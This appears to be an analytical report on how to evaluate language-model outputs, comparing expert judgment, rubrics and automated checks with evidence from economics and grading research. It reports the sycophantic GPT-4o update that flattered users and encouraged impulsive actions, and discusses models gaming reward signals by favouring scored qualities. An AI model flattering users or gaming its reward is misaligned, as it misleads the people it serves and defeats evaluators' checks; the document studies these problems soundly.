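In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians and five mathematics teachers to write criteria for judging answers to three tasks in their field, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three answers to it. Their criteria changed after they read the answers. One dietitian, for example, ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. But the experts had written down much of their specialist knowledge before seeing any answers, including exact limits on the added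 sugar in a breakfast cereal.

Many of the later criteria were about presentation. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before they saw the outputs, but wrote an average of 4.2 each afterwards. Some additions matched what was on the screen. For example, one dietitian who had read neatly formatted answers asked for a bulleted list. Szymanski and colleagues say the experts may have been fitting their criteria to the outputs. If so, experts can list more of their criteria in advance than the first study suggests, and some of what they add later deserves less trust.

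Practice does not necessarily make people better at evaluating AI outputs. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not clearly more accurate. They tended to trust answers with many references, whether or not the references were genuine or relevant.

### The GPT-4o release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after some of its own experts had expressed doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their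 interests.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of tasks in mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. These offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their ratings and behavior with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks." Some reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. The update had good test results, and OpenAI launched it despite these impressions, mainly because users had responded well.

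OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, but it also reinforced their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn update as "overly flattering or agreeable."

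In the longer account, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said that the testers had sensed a problem that its other measures missed. It then changed its rules so that problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. The company also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, consider an extra trial stage with volunteers, and add tests for sycophancy.

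The testers were right that something was wrong, but they did not identify it as sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Their warning was a reason to investigate, but it did not show what to fix.

In this case, trained testers disagreed with both the automatic tests and ordinary users. The A/B test recorded users' preferences, and so did the new reward that had probably made the model more sycophantic. The case therefore supports expert judgment over popularity at least as much as over automatic checks.

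It is also a weak example of tacit knowledge, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. No test required for launch measured sycophancy, and a good automatic test might have caught the problem too.

### Auditing, disagreement and hindsight

If a tester says only that a model feels wrong, other people have little to examine. The tester may have noticed a real fault, or may just dislike an unfamiliar style. Supporters of expert judgment may answer that experts can often give reasons afterwards, and that score sheets are less transparent than they seem when teachers choose the grade first and fill in the scores to match. This criticism is fair when people fill in rubrics, but it is less convincing against a program, which anyone can inspect and run again.

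Experts also disagree, as the HealthBench physicians often did, but written rules do not necessarily solve this. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same code to identical conditions. The inspectors disagreed less when they reviewed one another's work, but adding rules did not help.

The same expert can also give different ratings at different times. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate seven research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared both times, though the researchers were not told this. Ratings varied so much that a researcher's score for that idea had to move by about 4.4 points on a 10-point scale before the change could confidently be called real. However, the importance the researchers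 gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. Their priorities may therefore be a stable target, even though a single rating measures them poorly.

This variability can make an AI system appear to improve. Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to tune a system that selected AI-generated ideas. Its new selections scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the repeated idea's score rose by 0.44, so there was no evidence of a real gain. The repeated idea's rise could have been chance, so the experiment is better evidence that single ratings are noisy than that the researchers' standards had changed.

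Another weakness of the GPT-4o case as evidence is that people remember it because the experts were right. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year, and its account describes the testers' doubts about only one. Judging how far to trust the testers would also require knowing how often they doubted a harmless update or approved a bad one. The research on experts and formulas is more informative here because researchers counted the experts' failures as well as their successes.

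Even testers who are usually wrong may deserve the power to delay a launch. If a harmful release is ten times as bad as a needless delay, it is better to wait whenever the chance that they are right is above 1 in 11. This reasoning does not justify using their verdicts as a reward, because a launch decision uses their judgment once, while training would push the model toward whatever they approve of, including their shared mistakes. The new reward in the GPT-4o update came from users' ratings, not the testers', which may be one reason the testers could still notice that something was wrong.

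## The case for combining checks and judgment

OpenAI's testers judged GPT-4o separately from the reward used to train it. Supporters of combining checks and judgment would keep the two separate on purpose. Automatic checks miss whatever nobody wrote into them, while experts are slow and often disagree. Supporters argue that because the two fail differently, each should be used to assess the part of quality it distorts least. For example, they would use a test suite to check whether a program works and have an experienced programmer decide whether it is worth keeping.

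The argument depends on the faults really being different. If a rubric and a doctor both overrate long answers, using them together corrects nothing.

Employers had this problem long before AI developers did. They can measure some of what they want from a worker but not all of it, and economists have studied what happens when employers pay for the part they can measure.

### Rewarding one task out of several

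*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the test. Both can be right, because pay affects how hard people work and how they divide their attention among their duties.

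Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between basic skills, which a test measures, and reasoning, which nobody measures. Each extra hour on a subject helps less than the one before, so let the value of each subject be 10 × √hours. The school cares equally about both, and so does the teacher until the school offers a bonus for test results. If the bonus makes basic skills count k times as much as reasoning to the teacher, the best choice for the teacher is to spend k² hours on basic skills for every hour on reasoning.

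| k | Hours on basic skills | Hours on reasoning | Value of basic skills | Value of reasoning | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bonus) | 5 | 5 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 28.3 | 14.1 | 42.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |

With the largest bonus, the measured result rises by about a third while the total falls by about a tenth. A school that looked only at test scores would think the bonus was working.

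The example assumes that the teacher's hours are fixed. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus can increase the total amount of work, which may make up for the neglected task. But they also describe a case in which the best bonus is zero. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and the job is worthless if the builder takes none. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how the time is split between speed and care. Even the smallest bonus for speed then leads the builder to focus entirely on speed.

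The result reverses when the tasks help each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, rewarding the first also leads to more teaching of reasoning. When tasks compete, an employer can split them into separate jobs and offer strong incentives only in the job that is easy to measure.

### Noise and distortion

The economist George Baker distinguished two faults in a performance measure, and Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, build on the distinction. Noise is chance variation that the worker cannot control. Distortion is a mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and the actions that raise the value. If one arrow represents how much each action adds to the value and another how much it adds to the measure, the angle between the arrows is the amount of distortion. In a simple one-period version of their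 model:

best reward = (F × G × cos θ) ÷ (G² + r × σ²)

- F and G are the lengths of the value arrow and the measure arrow.
- θ is the angle between them.
- r is how strongly the worker dislikes risk.
- σ² is the variance of the noise.

Suppose good teaching adds one unit to both the value and the test score, while drilling old exam questions adds one unit to the score and nothing to the value. The angle between value and score is then 45 degrees, and the best reward is half what it would be with a perfect measure, even if the test has no noise. Now suppose drilling does not raise the score but luck affects it, with r × σ² equal to 1. The best reward is again half as large as with a perfect measure. Averaging many test results would reduce the noise in the second case, but it would not help in the first, because drilling raises every result.

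A measure may not become distorted until rewards depend on it. Kaarbøe and Olsen repeat Baker's example of a school that tests its students but does not use the scores to motivate teachers. The scores are informative because teachers have little reason to drill students for the test. Once teachers' pay depends on the scores, the scores become less informative. A score for AI outputs can also become less informative once it is used as a reward.

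Kaarbøe and Olsen add that teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus, because good scores can lead to a later raise. Developers create a similar but weaker pressure when they never train on a benchmark but use it to choose which version of a model to release.

### Pairing a formula with a supervisor's judgment

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) gives examples of pay formulas that backfired. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, so managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services before receiving them. Sears paid mechanics based on the profit from repairs, and mechanics misled customers into buying repairs they didn't need.

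Many firms therefore add a supervisor's opinion. At Lincoln Electric, which made welding equipment, workers earned about half their pay from the number of items they produced and the other half from a bonus based on supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. Productivity was more than twice the industry average, although we can't tell from one successful company how much the pay system contributed.

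A court can enforce a price per item but not a promise to reward cooperation, so workers have to trust the firm to keep that promise. Baker and colleagues worked out when that trust is reasonable. Suppose a firm earns $100 a year from a worker when it uses both a formula and a promised bonus. If it broke its promise, it would have to rely on the formula alone and earn $60. Keeping the promise is worth $40 a year, or $400 in total at a discount rate of 10%, so the worker can believe a promised bonus of up to $400. If a better formula would earn $95 on its own, keeping the promise is worth only $5 a year, and the largest believable bonus falls to about $50. A good objective measure can make subjective rewards unworkable, even when including them would produce the best result.

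A formula can also strengthen subjective rewards. If the formula is too crude to be profitable alone, a firm that breaks its promise to pay a subjective bonus can't profitably rely on the formula instead. Improving the formula then makes the relationship more valuable without making it more tempting to break the promise, so the firm can credibly promise a larger bonus. Under some conditions, the two methods work only in combination.

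Supervisors can also keep the measure and change how much it counts. If a supervisor sees that unusual conditions doubled the effect of a worker's effort on the item count, the firm can halve the pay per item. Baker and colleagues describe a law firm, a composite of real ones, whose pay committee looked at hours billed and fees collected but refused to set fixed weights because it feared that partners would tailor their work to the formula. The partners later complained that the system was not objective enough.

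Car dealerships seem to follow similar principles. According to *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, they give more weight to measures with less risk, distortion and room for manipulation. They also use rewards decided afterwards, such as promotions, to deter managers from manipulating the numbers. This is evidence of what firms do, but only indirect evidence of what works best.

### From workers to models

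Some of the economics does not apply to language models, because they don't get tired, dislike risk or sign contracts. With no dislike of risk, r is 0 and noise drops out of the formula for the best reward. Noise still slows learning, but distortion is the more serious fault. Broken promises are not a problem in training, because software calculates the reward. They may be a problem inside the company, where good automatic scores make it easier to ignore reviewers, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o testers.

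Model training has no good equivalent of the fixed wage. A teacher on a fixed wage still teaches, but a model that gets the same reward for every answer to a prompt learns nothing from that prompt.

What does carry over is that a model moves toward whatever its reward favors. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model on this basis. They assume that quality has more dimensions than any evaluation can cover and that a model has a fixed budget to spread across them. The model does not have to want anything. It only has to behave as if it were maximizing a blend of the reward and the designer's real goals. They then calculate a distortion index for each dimension:

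index for a scored dimension = λ × (weight in the reward ÷ true importance) + (1 − λ)

index for an unscored dimension = 1 − λ

Here λ is the share of the model's behavior that the reward drives, from 0 to 1. If λ is 0.5 and a scored quality has exactly the right weight, its index is 1, while an unscored quality has an index of 0.5. With two equally important qualities, that ratio gives the eight-to-two split of hours in the teaching example. Weighting a rubric's criteria correctly therefore does not protect the qualities that the rubric omits.

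Wang and Huang apply their result to human ratings, and to ratings combined with automated checks, because these also cover only part of quality. They argue that combining the two can shrink the gap but not close it.

The assumption of a fixed budget is the most doubtful. A model can write a longer answer, and learning to be correct may also make its answers clearer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the model's wrong answers also misled people less often, although nobody had rewarded that. In the medical answer that gave the advice to call 911 too late, the limit was the patient's attention rather than the model's budget.

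### Three ways to combine them

The simplest combination uses checks as a minimum standard and has experts rank whatever passes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an automated version in which a program runs tests and a trained judge then rates style, explanation or safety.

*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method built on this principle. The method sorts a group of answers by correctness, then sorts equally correct answers by their score from a process reward model. This is a language model trained to rate steps of reasoning, and it stands in for the expert. The top-ranked answer gets a weight of +2 in training and the bottom one −2, with the rest evenly spaced between them. Suppose three of six answers are correct, and a wrong answer has the reward model's highest score. The wrong answer ranks fourth and gets −0.4, so training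 makes it less likely. If the answers were sorted by the reward model's score alone, it would get +2.

On four sets of medical questions, models trained this way averaged 65.2% correct, compared with 62.7% for models trained on correctness and formatting. On judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, they averaged 59.5% and 57.7% respectively, while models trained on preference and formatting averaged 54.7%. A rival method that also checked individual reasoning steps automatically did slightly better, at 60.8%. Because these figures measure accuracy, they show that a preference score can help a model answer correctly, but not that experts would prefer its work.

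When every answer in a group is wrong, the method ranks them entirely by preference, and the most appealing wrong answer gets +2. A designer could avoid this by skipping such groups. Ranking by the check first makes little sense for detailed rubric scores, since an answer with 0.71 would always beat one with 0.70 and the experts would only break exact ties. A rubric therefore needs a pass mark before it can serve as a minimum standard.

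A weighted mix adds the two scores instead:

reward = α × check + (1 − α) × preference

Suppose a combined score gives the check a weight of α and preference a weight of 1 − α. A right answer scores 1 on the check and 0.2 on preference, while a wrong answer scores 0 and 0.9. If α is 0.4, the right answer gets 0.52 and the wrong one 0.54. Pronesti and colleagues show that, with a pass-or-fail check and preference scores from 0 to 1, α must be above 0.5 to guarantee that every right answer beats every wrong one. Their own method did better than the mixtures they tried. *VeriGate* (2026) and *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) also report that simple mixing worked less well than using the check's result to control how the other score is used.

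This evidence supports using a check as a minimum standard when the check is usually right about something essential. It is less relevant when a rubric's criteria are in doubt. In that case, combining the rubric score with judgment at least lets a much clearer answer beat one that meets a single extra minor criterion.

In the remaining arrangement, the checks supply the whole reward, and experts read samples of the outputs and revise the checks, like the supervisor who changes how much the item count matters. This keeps the experts' passing impressions out of the reward, because their views enter only as written changes that other people can inspect. Whether such revisions improve a rubric has to be tested by experiment. Unlike a dealership manager, who can foresee a review and hold back, a model changes in training only through the rewards it has already received, so an audit usually finds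 a fault after the model has begun to learn it.

### Inherited faults, weights and expert time

Critics can reply that a combination has the faults of both parts. If a checker wrongly rejects a correct answer, a strict minimum standard prevents the experts from accepting it. Among the answers that pass, the model still learns any biases the judge has. These biases may matter more as training goes on, because once a model gets nearly everything right, most groups contain only correct answers, and preference alone determines what it learns from them. Pronesti and colleagues report that their method limits the harm from exploiting the preference score during long training, but they do not claim that it prevents the exploitation.

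Someone who combines checks and judgment must still decide how much each counts. Setting a minimum standard is also such a decision, because it means no amount of clarity or insight can make up for a failed check. That is reasonable when a program gives wrong results, but harder to defend when the failed check is one debatable line in a rubric.

Expert time limits all three arrangements. The medical training set that Pronesti and colleagues used has about 23,500 questions, and the model wrote eight answers to each, for a total of about 188,000. An expert who spent two minutes on each answer would need almost 6,300 hours, or about three years of full-time work. In practice, a trained model has to rank the answers in place of experts.

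Auditing takes much less time, since experts can review 200 answers in less than seven hours at the same speed. But a random sample of 200 has about an 82% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in every thousand answers. If the checks reward that fault, training will make it more common, and the experts may not see it until it has spread.

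## Do separate criteria make raters agree more?

An expert can audit 200 answers in a day, but the audit is worth little if a second expert would reach different verdicts. Supporters of checkable criteria think experts disagree mostly because they are inconsistent, so narrower questions should make them agree more. But if experts disagree because they value different things, they will instead disagree about which questions to ask.

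Research on school grading partly supports both sides. Jönsson and Balan cite a 1930 study in which 61 teachers marked the same history and geography work twice, 11 weeks apart. On most of the assignments, only about a quarter of the teachers gave the same mark both times. These changes in teachers' own marks are plainly noise, and rubrics have not reliably removed it. A 2007 review that Jönsson and Balan also cite found that most assessments with rubrics fell short of acceptable reliability.

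### Experiments on grading

In their own experiment, Jönsson and Balan randomly assigned 24 teachers to two ways of grading the same four 12-year-olds, who were learning English as a foreign language and had each written four pieces. Thirteen teachers received the pieces in stages over a semester, graded each one, and then gave each student an overall grade. The other 11 received everything at once and gave only the overall grade. Pairs of teachers in the first group gave a student the same overall grade 66% of the time (kappa 0.60), compared with 46% in the second group (kappa 0.41).

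However, the experiment divided the work by assignment, not by criterion, and teachers in the first group still gave each piece a single grade. The result supports judging smaller pieces of work, and perhaps spending longer on them, but it provides little evidence for or against checklists. Four students are also a small sample for a general conclusion.

The teachers agreed more than their grades suggest. Both groups gave similar reasons for their grades and ranked the students almost identically, with average rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.94. They disagreed mainly about the cutoffs between grades. That disagreement matters a great deal to a student who needs a certain grade, but less in Group Relative Policy Optimization, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

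Schipolowski and Böhme (2016), in *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education*, tested rubric-style criteria on short texts by 1,365 German eighth-graders. Seven raters marked texts on 14 yes-or-no criteria, such as correct grammar, coherence and the presence of the main arguments. Another seven gave each text an overall rating on a five-level scale. Training took about 80 hours for each method. For each of the seven writing tasks, two raters from the same group independently scored about 200 texts.

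Raters agreed poorly on a typical criterion, with a median kappa of 0.46, while the overall rating reached 0.69 on a comparable measure. They agreed so little about vocabulary that the researchers dropped it from later analyses. But agreement on the sum of all 14 verdicts was 0.73, slightly higher than on the overall rating.

The cleanest comparison has the same raters score the same work with and without separate criteria. Han and Huang (2017), in *Examining the Impact of Scoring Methods on the Institutional EFL Writing Assessment*, had ten raters at a Turkish university score 36 essays holistically and then, three weeks later, analytically, with separate points for grammar, content, organization, style and mechanics. A single rater's score had a reliability of 0.43 with holistic scoring and 0.41 with analytic scoring. The average of all ten raters' scores had a reliability of 0.88 with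 holistic scoring and 0.87 with analytic scoring.

The totals were almost equally reliable, but the errors behind them differed. Differences in strictness between raters made up 18% of the variation in holistic scores and 10% in analytic scores. The remaining disagreement, including disagreement about which essays were better, made up 40% and 50%. Separate criteria seem to have made the raters more equally strict but less likely to agree on the ranking of the essays. When only the ranking matters, as in training, differences in strictness can be ignored. Han and Huang's figures then imply a single-rater reliability of 0.52 for holistic scoring and 0.45 for analytic scoring, which slightly favors holistic scoring. However, all the raters scored holistically first, so the order of the two sessions may have affected the result.

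In another Turkish study, *Reliability of Raters for Writing Assessment*, Çetin (2011) asked 31 mostly new teachers with almost no preparation to score 344 essays, either analytically, with an eight-part rubric, or holistically, with no written guide. The correlation between two raters' scores was 0.78 when both scored holistically and 0.68 when both scored analytically. Each pairing scored a different, small set of essays, so the gap could be chance. When one rater used the rubric and the other did not, the correlation was 0.60. If that lower figure is real, a doctor who scores holistically and a rubric judge will disagree partly because they use different methods, even if both are good at judging medical answers.

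Assessors' experience may matter more than whether they score holistically or analytically. In *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026) had pairs of assessors give undergraduate essays both a holistic and an analytic score. The two scores for the same essay did not differ significantly. Experienced assessors came closer than inexperienced ones to the grade the student finally received. However, experienced assessors may also have more influence over the final grade, which weakens this evidence for the title's claim. Two methods can also give similar average scores without being equally reliable.

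### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from comparing different things. In the German study, raters found a single yes-or-no criterion harder to agree on than an overall rating, but the total of many criteria was about as reliable as that rating. Adding the verdicts lets some of the raters' errors cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the effect:

reliability of a total = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

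Here k is the number of verdicts and r is each verdict's reliability. For 14 verdicts with a reliability of 0.46, the total should have a reliability of 0.92. The formula assumes that all the criteria measure the same quality and that a rater's errors on them are independent. If the criteria measured unrelated qualities, the total's reliability would stay at 0.46. The actual figure, 0.73, lies between the two. Raters who like a text may also be generous on every criterion, and errors of that kind do not cancel when the verdicts are added.

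In *Analytic Versus Holistic Scoring of Science Performance Tasks*, Klein, Stecher, Shavelson and colleagues (1998) found that readers agreed more closely when they scored students' answers analytically, though this took much longer than holistic scoring. Once the researchers averaged the scores over all the questions in a task, holistic scores were just as reliable.

The same formula applies to adding raters. It predicts that Han and Huang's figure of 0.43 for a single rater would rise to 0.88 with ten raters, which matches what they found. For the German texts, it predicts that averaging two raters' overall ratings would give a figure of 0.82, higher than that for one rater's verdicts on all 14 criteria. A developer who can pay for more expert time might therefore gain more from a second rater than from a longer checklist.

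Training probably explains some of the differences too, but the studies don't show how much. The German raters trained for 80 hours per method, Han and Huang's for about 25 minutes, and Çetin's not at all. Çetin's untrained holistic raters agreed at least as well as the analytic ones, though one would expect criteria to help most when the alternative is no written guide. Reliability figures also depend on the essays, because raters agree more easily when the work varies widely in quality. Han and Huang deliberately chose good, average and poor essays.

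The German study also allows a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement is noise, because each rater scored 30 texts per task a second time. Raters' consistency with themselves was 0.84 on the holistic scales, while agreement between raters was 0.69 on the overall rating. This means that about 31% of the variation in ratings was not explained by differences between the texts, and about 16% remained when raters were compared only with themselves. By this estimate, roughly half of the disagreement was inconsistency and half was lasting differences between people. The split is nearly the same for the single criteria, where self-consistency was 0.71 and agreement between raters was 0.46. Criteria did not remove either kind of disagreement, even after long training in a shared standard. Raters may have remembered some texts, in which case the estimate understates their inconsistency.

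### Comparative judgment

Comparative judgment deals with inconsistency by changing the task. A judge sees two pieces of work and says which is better, without giving either a grade. Different judges see different pairs, and a program then finds the quality values that best explain all their choices. The method grew out of work by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. A common version uses this formula:

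probability that A beats B = e^(a − b) ÷ (1 + e^(a − b))

Here a and b are the quality values of the two pieces. If the values are equal, each piece wins half the time. If A is one point better, a judge picks it about 73% of the time. A single choice is weak evidence, but if nine judges compared the two pieces independently, the majority would pick the better one about 93% of the time. The program gets a similar benefit without repeating the same pair, because it estimates each piece's value from all its comparisons with other pieces.

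Differences in strictness between judges don't matter here, since nobody gives a grade. The judges also don't have to list their criteria, which avoids several of Sadler's objections. But the reliability is that of the pooled ranking, so any two judges may still disagree often. Pooling also doesn't remove a bias the judges share. Developers often use the same formula to train reward models on people's choices between answers.

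### Experts judging AI outputs

With AI outputs, experts have agreed only moderately when comparing whole pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. Experts in each occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a human professional, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. An automated grader, a language model that made the same comparisons, agreed with them 66% of the time.

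In these figures, a pair of verdicts counts as half an agreement if one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two people choosing at random among the three possible verdicts would score about 56%, so 71% is only about 15 points above chance.

Experts can agree far more often when they judge separate criteria. For *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) had three experts check an AI's work on 50 of the tasks against each task's rubric. The experts agreed on 99.8% of verdicts, and an automated grader agreed with them on 96.2%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.996 among the experts, so a high pass rate does not explain their agreement.

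For this test, the researchers kept only criteria with a weight of at least 3 out of 5 and removed some redundant ones that good work easily passed. Most of the remaining criteria were factual checks, such as whether a calculated value fell within a stated tolerance. Singh and colleagues say that near-unanimous agreement is to be expected on criteria like these. Two architects, for example, can agree that a drawing gives the correct floor area but disagree about whether the building is any good. The gap between 71% and 99.8% therefore reflects a change of question as well as method.

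HealthBench has criteria that call for more judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one of 34 criteria. Two physicians judged most cases. Disagreement ranged from 19% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30% for criteria about seeking missing information. The overall kappa was about 0.4, close to the 0.42 that GDPval's experts would have had if they had never declared a tie and had chosen each side equally often. After allowing for chance, the physicians, who judged one written criterion at a time, seem to have agreed no better than GDPval's experts, who compared whole pieces of work.

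HealthBench reports agreement as a macro F1 score, which *LiveMedBench* (2026) also uses and explains. The calculation treats one physician's verdicts as correct and the other's as predictions:

F1 for "met" = (2 × cases both call met) ÷ (2 × cases both call met + cases they disagree on)

A second score does the same for "not met," and macro F1 is the average of the two, so the rarer failing verdicts count as much as the passing ones. If two physicians each pass 77% of cases and disagree on 22.5%, they score 0.85 on "met," 0.51 on "not met" and 0.68 overall. Two physicians who passed cases at random, at the same rate as each other, would score about 0.5. The 0.65 that physicians reached on emergency referrals is therefore less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

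Results from other benchmarks fall between those of HealthBench and MKA. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts checked answers to 101 professional problems against written criteria. In *EverydayBench* (2026), annotators scored parts of a rubric for everyday digital tasks and also checked whether web pages supported an AI agent's claims. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), PhD-level annotators checked whether research reports contained specific pieces of knowledge.

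| Source | What the raters judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a medical answer meets a criterion | About 0.4 |
| *PRBench* | Whether an answer to a professional problem meets a criterion | 0.59 |
| *EverydayBench* | How well a completed task does on part of a rubric | 0.64 |
| *EverydayBench* | Whether a web page supports a claim | 0.81 |
| *DRBench Pro* | Whether a report contains a required piece of knowledge | 0.84 |
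| Singh and colleagues | Whether professional work meets a mostly factual criterion | 0.996 |

The studies used different versions of kappa and different numbers of possible verdicts, so small gaps in the table mean little. Still, raters tend to agree more on questions that depend more on looking something up. *EverydayBench* found this within a single project, where annotators agreed more about sources than about rubric scores. Making criteria factual seems to improve agreement more than separating them does.

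A rubric writer can therefore raise agreement by removing every criterion that needs judgment. For the medical answer with the late advice to call 911, the writer might replace "the referral is clear enough to act on" with "the answer mentions 911." Raters would agree almost perfectly on the new criterion, but the bad answer would pass.

### Agreeing on which criteria matter

In all these tests, the raters received the criteria from someone else. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) had raters write their own. Three annotators trained in grading business-school cases judged the same ten AI answers. For each question, they read the case and the instructor's solution and wrote a rubric before they saw the AI's answer.

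The rubrics averaged 10.7 items, and two people's rubrics for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 items. When the annotators applied their own rubrics, their scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other in only 46.7% of comparisons. One answer received scores ranging from 0% to 100%. The sample is tiny, and the researchers did not separate the effect of choosing different criteria from the effect of applying them more or less strictly. Length is also a crude measure of how much rubrics differ, since two 11-item rubrics might have nothing in common.

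The annotators then read a rubric that a language model had generated from the instructor's solution, and they called it acceptable or mainly acceptable every time. The same person can evidently find several different rubrics reasonable, even when those rubrics would lead to very different scores for the same answer. An expert's approval of a rubric is therefore weak evidence that the expert would have chosen the same criteria.

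The choice of criteria can have a large effect on which answer raters prefer. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people chose the better of two answers in 100 cases, using either criteria written by people or criteria generated by a language model. With the generated criteria, their accuracy dropped to 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A language model's accuracy on the same task fell from 83% with the human-written criteria to 54% with the generated ones.

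The 99.8% agreement in MKA shows that experts can apply its rubrics the same way, but not that they would have written the same rubrics. To test that, researchers would need to have several experts independently write rubrics for the same task, then check whether those rubrics rank the same pieces of work in the same order.

### What 71% agreement implies about accuracy

Developers often compare an automated grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues, for example, describe their grader as only five percentage points below the human figure of 71%. A grader could exceed that figure, although the comparison makes it look like an upper limit.

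Suppose that every comparison has one correct verdict and only two options, with no ties. Suppose also that each expert finds the correct verdict with probability p and that their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between experts = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 71% gives a p of about 0.82, so each expert would be right 82% of the time. If the grader is right with probability g, then:

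agreement with an expert = (p × g) + ((1 − p) × (1 − g))

An agreement of 66% gives a grader accuracy, g, of about 0.75, so the five-point gap in agreement becomes a gap of seven or eight points in accuracy. A perfect grader would agree with an individual expert 82% of the time, well above the supposed ceiling. A majority vote of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, which is a strong argument for using panels.

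These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The calculation treats all comparisons as equally hard, but Patwardhan and colleagues found more agreement about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. If 42% of comparisons were obvious to every expert and experts guessed at random on the other 58%, they would still agree 71% of the time. But each expert would be right only 71% of the time, and a panel would do no better on the comparisons where they guessed. The grader would be right on about 88% of the obvious comparisons. If experts' errors are independent, the average expert is right at most 82% of the time, and the true figure could be much lower.

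There may also be no single correct verdict. If 82% of a profession preferred one piece of work in every pair and 18% preferred the other, and nobody made a mistake, two experts chosen at random would again agree 71% of the time. A larger panel would measure how the profession is divided, but the minority would not be wrong. This kind of disagreement is plausible for GDPval, where experts considered appearance and style as well as accuracy. One expert may accept an ugly slide deck if the numbers are right, while another may reject it because they know the client would.

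Shared errors, by contrast, raise agreement without raising accuracy. Neither formula can detect them because both use only agreement. Ties are another problem because the published percentages give half credit for some of them, while the formulas leave them out.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Testing whether separate criteria make raters agree more would require the same experts to score the same outputs twice holistically and twice by criteria. Han and Huang used the same raters for both methods but did not repeat either. Schipolowski and Böhme repeated the scoring but used mostly different people for each method.

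Repeating the scoring can separate two explanations that both predict 71% agreement between experts. If experts disagree because each makes independent errors 18% of the time, an expert who sees the same pair again a few weeks later will make the same choice only about 71% of the time. If they disagree because they have different priorities, each expert will nearly always repeat the original choice. Zhang and colleagues' study of research ideas hints that both explanations apply, since individual ratings varied a lot while the researchers' priorities stayed fairly stable.

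Half the experts should start with the criteria and half with the overall score, so that practice does not favor one method. The outputs should include several answers to each prompt, as in training. Researchers should compare the overall score with the rubric total, because agreement on single criteria is weak evidence of agreement on the total. Some experts should also write their own criteria.

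If experts contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another, and scoring by criteria reduces both, then much of their disagreement is noise that a rubric can remove. But if each expert is consistent and the experts still disagree with one another, a shared rubric will make their scores agree only because someone has chosen whose priorities it reflects.

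## Do separate criteria capture expertise?

Raters can agree perfectly on a score that measures the wrong thing. The psychologist Samuel Messick described two ways this happens. A test may leave out part of the quality it is supposed to measure, as a driving test does if it includes no motorway driving. Messick called this construct underrepresentation. Or something irrelevant may affect the scores, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a driving theory test written in needlessly difficult language partly measures reading ability.

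A rubric for the medical answer that advises calling 911 only late in the text may not include a criterion for where the advice appears. It may also reward length, because longer answers mention more things. Overall judgments can have similar faults, as when a reader misses a factual error or gives credit for a confident tone.

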